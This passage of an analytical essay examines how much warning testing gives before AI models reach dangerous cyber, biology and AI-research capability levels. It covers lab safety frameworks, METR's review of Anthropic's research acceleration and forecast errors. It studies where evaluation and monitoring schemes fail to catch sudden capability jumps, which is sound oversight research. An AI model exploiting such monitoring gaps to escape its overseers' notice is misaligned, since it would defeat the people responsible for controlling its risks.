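Smooth growth can also be fast. If the time horizon doubled every month, AI would cross the 3.4-doubling gap in 3.4 months, and a three-month testing delay would leave less than two weeks of warning. If the doubling time instead fell from 3.6 to 1.8 months halfway across the gap, the warning would shrink from 12 months to about nine, before subtracting any testing delay.

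Harm can also begin suddenly while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose a cyberattack requires 50 correct steps in a row, and a model's error rate per step halves every seven months.

| Months from start | Error rate per step | Chance that the whole attack works | Chance of at least one success in 20 test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 7 | 5% | 8% | 80% |
| 14 | 2.5% | 28% | nearly 100% |

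Testers who run only the whole attack will probably see their first success around month seven. By month 14, the attack works more than a quarter of the time. Testers who measure single steps can see errors decline from the start, which gives them about twice as much warning, but they need to know which steps matter. An attack whose steps aren't independent would follow a different curve.

Companies also use models internally before releasing them. If they do so for four months, outsiders who test only released models have four months less warning, which is more than one doubling of the time horizon at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Some harms don't require a release, because a model inside the company can speed up AI research or attack the company's own systems. OpenAI's suspicion about Astra concerned an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*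 (2026) describes a few days of internal tests, after which the company could not rule out the critical level.

### What a true plateau would buy

If AI really stops improving between the alarm and danger levels, the warning time grows by the length of the plateau. A one-year plateau would extend the warning from the 12 months expected under smooth growth to 24, if progress then resumed at its old pace.

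A plateau below the alarm level can have the opposite effect. Suppose the best time horizon stays at 15 hours for a year and then jumps to 170. The average pace over the year is close to one doubling every 3.6 months, but there is no warning, because the first model above the alarm level is also above the danger level. If the horizon had stayed at 20 hours, the alarm would have come more than a year before the jump. An alarm level just above a plateau is therefore a bad choice, because models may not reach it until a burst.

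Developers could also create a plateau on purpose. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and equals e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

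Like the loss, perplexity is easier to forecast than most test scores, but it is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model much more capable without a matching fall in perplexity. Dangerous abilities could therefore keep growing under a limit on perplexity alone.

Pachocki doesn't expect progress to level off by itself. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his warning that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in model training as early as 2027. A week after his proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If only one company observed such a limit, the world would reach the danger level later only if that company's rivals were well behind.

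### How soon would anyone notice a change of pace?

Warning estimates rely on a measured rate, and it takes time to notice that the rate has changed. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how long this takes. They simulated models whose capability began improving faster on a known date, let benchmarks get harder at a constant pace, and generated the scores the models would earn. They estimated capability from those scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the leading models' estimated capability. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the earlier slope by a set factor.

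Detecting a doubling in the pace of progress took two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect, with detection taking about four times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. A larger acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without acceleration, it reported one 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real doubling of the pace had a one-in-five chance of occurring in the period studied, and the method always detected it, only about 40 percent of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using it along with other evidence to decide what to investigate.

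On real data, it found that the pace rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That increase, a factor of 1.95, is just below its threshold of two, so applying that threshold strictly would have missed a change that other measures also show.

A two-to-three-month delay is short compared with 24 months of warning, but the acceleration also shortens the warning. Suppose the doubling time falls from 7 to 3.5 months just as AI reaches the alarm level. Planners who rely on the old pace expect 24 months but have 12. If they take three months to notice the change, they have nine months left instead of the expected 21.

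*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), concludes that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time and looking for sudden jumps as well as extending trends. They also want governments to agree in advance on which events would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. In the example above, a two-week project of 80 hours is only about one doubling below the danger level. An alarm set there would give less than four months' warning at the current pace, which is too little for a six-month response.

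### How Anthropic sets its alarm levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, came close to using the formula above. It called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous capability. Anthropic measured the buffer in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives ninefold growth a year as an example of a normal pace. At that pace, a sixfold buffer would last almost ten months, leaving nearly seven after a three-month testing delay. At double the pace, the buffer would last about five months, leaving only about two.

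In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months, or a fourfold increase in effective computing power, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. It also replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. In its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not aimed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk minimal because, at the time, "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". Both the buffer and the reason for not establishing it therefore relied on the assumption of smooth growth.

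The current version, in force since July 2026, has no fixed buffer. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, including the risk from automated research. Any delay in testing before that conclusion adds to the 30 days.

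One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen without significant help from AI, and if AI is a plausible main cause. The comparison rate has to cover at least three generations of models. Because expected progress counts, Anthropic can act before the data confirm an acceleration, but the decision then depends on the company's judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out its earlier threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

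A long warning is worth less if nobody has to act on it, and Anthropic has narrowed its commitment to act. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, for example when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards, though it can still choose to pause in others.

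### How Google and OpenAI set theirs

In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test models often enough to get warning before one reached a critical level. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets no fixed testing schedule. Google tests a new leading model before its first external release and retests later versions if they are substantially more capable. It also sets an alert threshold far enough below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

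Suppose Google assessed models every six months and put a critical level at 167 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the alert threshold would have to be about 53 hours. If a model just below that threshold improved by two doublings before the next assessment, it would pass the critical level without setting off the alert. Google may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up, so the method can adapt to a faster trend, but it could still fail if a single jump were larger than the gap between the threshold and the critical level.

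Google has also added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, which could give earlier warning. Its rules are looser for internal use than for external release. For dangers from misuse, such as cyberattacks, Google requires safeguards on how people use a model only when it releases the model externally. For dangers from automated AI research, it also requires these safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not for further development.

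OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High level, and during development for models that reach its Critical level. Reaching High can therefore give warning of Critical, but only if enough time passes between the two. If one training run took a model from below High to Critical, OpenAI would need both sets of safeguards at once, with the stricter set in place before the run ended.

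OpenAI deals with this partly by testing more often. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company built automated tests because models now improve more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Checks during training could give a warning partway through a large gain. They would help less if the dangerous skill appeared suddenly between two checks, as some skills did in the experiments with small models.

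## How much warning has there been in practice?

AI companies have set capability thresholds for cyberattack, biology and AI research, and have announced when their models reached some of them. The dates give a rough record of real warning times, though a company may judge its models dangerous before or after they become so. The table uses a company's lower threshold as the alarm level and its higher one as the danger level.

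| Field | Early signal | Alarm level | Danger level | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Early 2024 | February 2026 (OpenAI) | August 2026 (OpenAI) | About 6 months |
| Biology | February 2025 | May 2025 (Anthropic) | Not reached by November 2026 | At least 17 months |
| AI research | February 2026 | November 2026 (Anthropic) | Not reached by November 2026 | Unknown |

### Cyberattack

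The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and 50 percent by late 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The system card for that model, GPT-5.3-Codex, describes this as a precaution, because OpenAI could not rule that level out. In August, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The six months between those two decisions equal the response time assumed in the previous section, so any delay in testing would have made the warning too short.

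AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, using an 80 percent success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. Two models that appeared in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were far above either trend.

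The trend up to February doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The April results don't fit this trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, and a doubling time of 4.7 months would have raised that to about 40 minutes by April. Mythos Preview instead solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. The comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend and there were only six tasks.

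Nobody can tell how large the jump was. The longest task takes 12 hours, and AISI had to limit each model to 2.5 million tokens per task because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

A separate test suggests that the jump was real. AISI has two simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish, with no active defense. No model had completed the attack on the second network until a later version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. That version also did better than the one AISI had tested first, so testing each model only once can miss part of a rise in capability.

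Hacking ability therefore rose fast for about two years, followed by a burst in April 2026. Anyone following the trend would have known that dangerous ability was coming but would have expected it later. The burst occurred at more than one company, and ability kept rising afterward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from September, reports the strongest hacking results of any model the company had released.

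Counts of newly recorded software flaws are another possible signal, from outside the laboratory. If the share that attackers exploit stays steady, that can sound reassuring even as the danger grows. For example, if the number of recorded flaws doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 in a year and attackers exploit 1 percent of them throughout, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 100 to 200.

Even so, such counts are poor evidence of a burst in attacking ability. They rise when defenders search harder, and yearly totals can't show whether an increase was sudden. They also lag, because AI can raise them only after models have become good at finding flaws.

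Defenders may get more time after a company reaches its danger level. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before similar ability becomes available without safeguards. The period ends permanently once someone releases an open-weight model with that ability, because nobody can recall the copies.

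### Biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

The lower threshold came with little notice. In February 2025, Anthropic warned in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card that its next model might well need stronger safeguards. Three months later it introduced them for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model gave this kind of help. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. It judged with some uncertainty that the model fell short of CB-2, and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed about Mythos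 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden change in advance (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

The gap of at least 17 months between the two levels is the longest in the table, but it partly reflects changes in how Anthropic defined the levels during that time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

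Unlike the other two fields, biology also has a large experiment on whether AI helps people do the real work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

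The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

To get around this floor effect, Hong and colleagues also counted partial progress. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. The same people appear at many of the steps, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. After seeing the results, they also chose to pool all the tasks, and they estimate that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a slight reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

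The models available to participants included Claude Opus 4, which had led Anthropic to introduce the stronger safeguards. Either Anthropic acted before the danger was real, or the trial was too small to detect it. The two findings also concern different people, since Anthropic's threshold is about users with a basic technical background, while most participants were undergraduates and half came from outside biology. Many had trouble getting useful answers. Two fifths of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

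The trial provides a baseline and a method for studying later models, but it does not estimate how dangerous they are. It ended in August 2025, so it tested no 2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It does show that models can score well on benchmarks yet give little practical help, since they were already beating experts on written laboratory questions. Whether that gap has since closed is unknown. The trial also does not address CB-2, which concerns replacing experts rather than helping beginners.

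The results also took almost six months to appear, which is about 1.6 doublings at the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reports for software tasks. A trial like this is too slow to provide warning by itself, though its count of partial steps would be a useful early measure in a faster test.

### AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers both the doubled pace of progress described in the previous section and a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. In the table, the doubling is the alarm level and full replacement is the danger level, although both are the same threshold in the policy.

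Signs of acceleration came in an irregular order. In February 2026, Anthropic found it harder to rule out that its previous threshold had been reached. In April, Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's internal capability index than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a graph that a gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Its author had speculated about the future pace shortly before the jump but did not anticipate it. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) points out that Mythos was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump.

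In May, METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for looking mainly at full automation and missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then (METR (2026)). But in June, METR judged the next model, Mythos 5, to be roughly on trend. In July, though, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, because Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The calculation assumes each line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagreed.

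### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then got much closer access, and from August 12 to October 29 a small team reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

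The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the estimates:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
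| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. The results of unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, though Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue this.

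Anthropic's progress sped up without a large jump. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a year of work puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of its old trend. AI Impacts would not call that a substantial discontinuity. The faster pace could still shorten the warning considerably, because the lead grows for as long as that pace lasts.

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which weakens Todd's explanation as an account of the whole year. Readers can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

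### Why the inputs moved first

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates its size as follows:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Because the estimates are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
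2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work done. Researchers' work therefore has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner at a faster pace, so maintaining that pace takes still more, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Self-reports are weak evidence, and the second step depends heavily on its assumption of equal importance. But if the reasoning is roughly right, researchers' output rises several-fold before the pace of capability progress doubles. The amount of merged code would then be a useful early signal, as long as someone checks that the code hasn't just become longer.

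### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's public statements moved toward the threshold over three months. In August it said that AI-driven acceleration was below a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the unredacted report was just under two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

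The gap between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, so the data could hardly show which side Anthropic was on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that models from July 15 had already crossed the threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

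*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might recognize a significant acceleration only after the fact. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might be about to meet the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 by itself did not meet the threshold. In the November 10 version of the filing, it declared the threshold met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

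Cotra had read METR's findings as showing that observed progress had already crossed the threshold. The dispute barely affects the date, but it matters for how alarms should work. A benchmark result reflects research from months before, so a company that waits for a clear trend acts late. In simulations, Ho and colleagues needed two to three months to detect that the pace had doubled. At Anthropic, the faster period began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later. Part of that delay came from having to find the cause as well as the change, and part from benchmarks on which models were approaching the maximum score.

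A warning based on expectations can come sooner, but outsiders can't check it. As Zinner points out, Anthropic hasn't revealed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company also has reason to disclose any risk that might come true in a stock-market filing, so the declaration may be more cautious than a research estimate. Publishing the forecasts, even after a delay, would let others see whether the expectations were more accurate than the trend.

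### How good were the forecasts?

A forecast can be too low because progress came in a burst or because the forecaster assumed too slow a rate. One way to tell is to redo the forecast with the rate measured later. If most of the error disappears, the assumed rate was the problem.

A contest that the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 contains a clear case of a burst. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for the end of June 2022:

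| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognition of deliberately distorted images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The score on MATH came from Google's Minerva, which appeared at the end of June. The published record until then was about 7 percent, so a week earlier the forecast would have looked too optimistic. Minerva was a very large model with extra training on scientific text. It wrote out its reasoning, and its final answer was the most common of many attempts. Even with a single attempt, it scored 33.6 percent. No steady rate of progress based on the earlier results would have predicted this. The MMLU result came from Chinchilla, and the forecast error was much smaller. On distorted images, the forecasters overestimated progress.

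Expert surveys are harder to score because they concern distant events. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2022 and again in 2023 when machines would outperform people at every task. In 2022 they gave this an even chance of happening by 2060, and in 2023 by 2047. Something had evidently surprised the researchers, but we can't tell from their answers whether it was a jump or a faster trend. The answers also depend on the wording. The 2023 survey included a separate question about when machines could fully automate all occupations, and the even-chance date for that was 2116.

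Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year was too low mainly because it assumed too slow a growth rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a five-hour horizon in late November 2025. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would grow to about eight hours by early February and 60 hours by the end of 2026. The wide range around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 includes eight hours, so that result is compatible with a steady trend at that faster pace. Opus 4.6 also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra's revised guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

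The faster rate had been visible for some time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, but only six models supported it. Forecasters had to choose between this short record and a longer one that reflected an outdated pace. AISI corrected a similar error about the rate when it revised its doubling time from eight months to 4.7, but the April models that followed were a burst.

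Forecasters missed a change in the pace of AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The group behind *AI 2027* was also surprised. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7 (about 2^0.8) from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent. They all now expect AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027. METR's assessment was the largest single reason they changed their forecast, so the new forecast doesn't independently support that assessment.

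Some forecasts were too high. In a companion study to the biology trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent, so the predictions overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them. *AI 2027* overestimated the August 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified by ten points, and Brundage was too optimistic in 2017 about what Atari programs could do with a given amount of computing power.

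Underestimates are probably overrepresented in this record, because forecasters have a reason to write about it when results surpass their predictions within weeks, while a prediction that fails slowly attracts less attention. The overestimates, in the biology trial and on Montezuma's Revenge (an Atari game with rare rewards), both involved tasks with many steps and little partial credit, where general ability may improve for a long time before the final score does.
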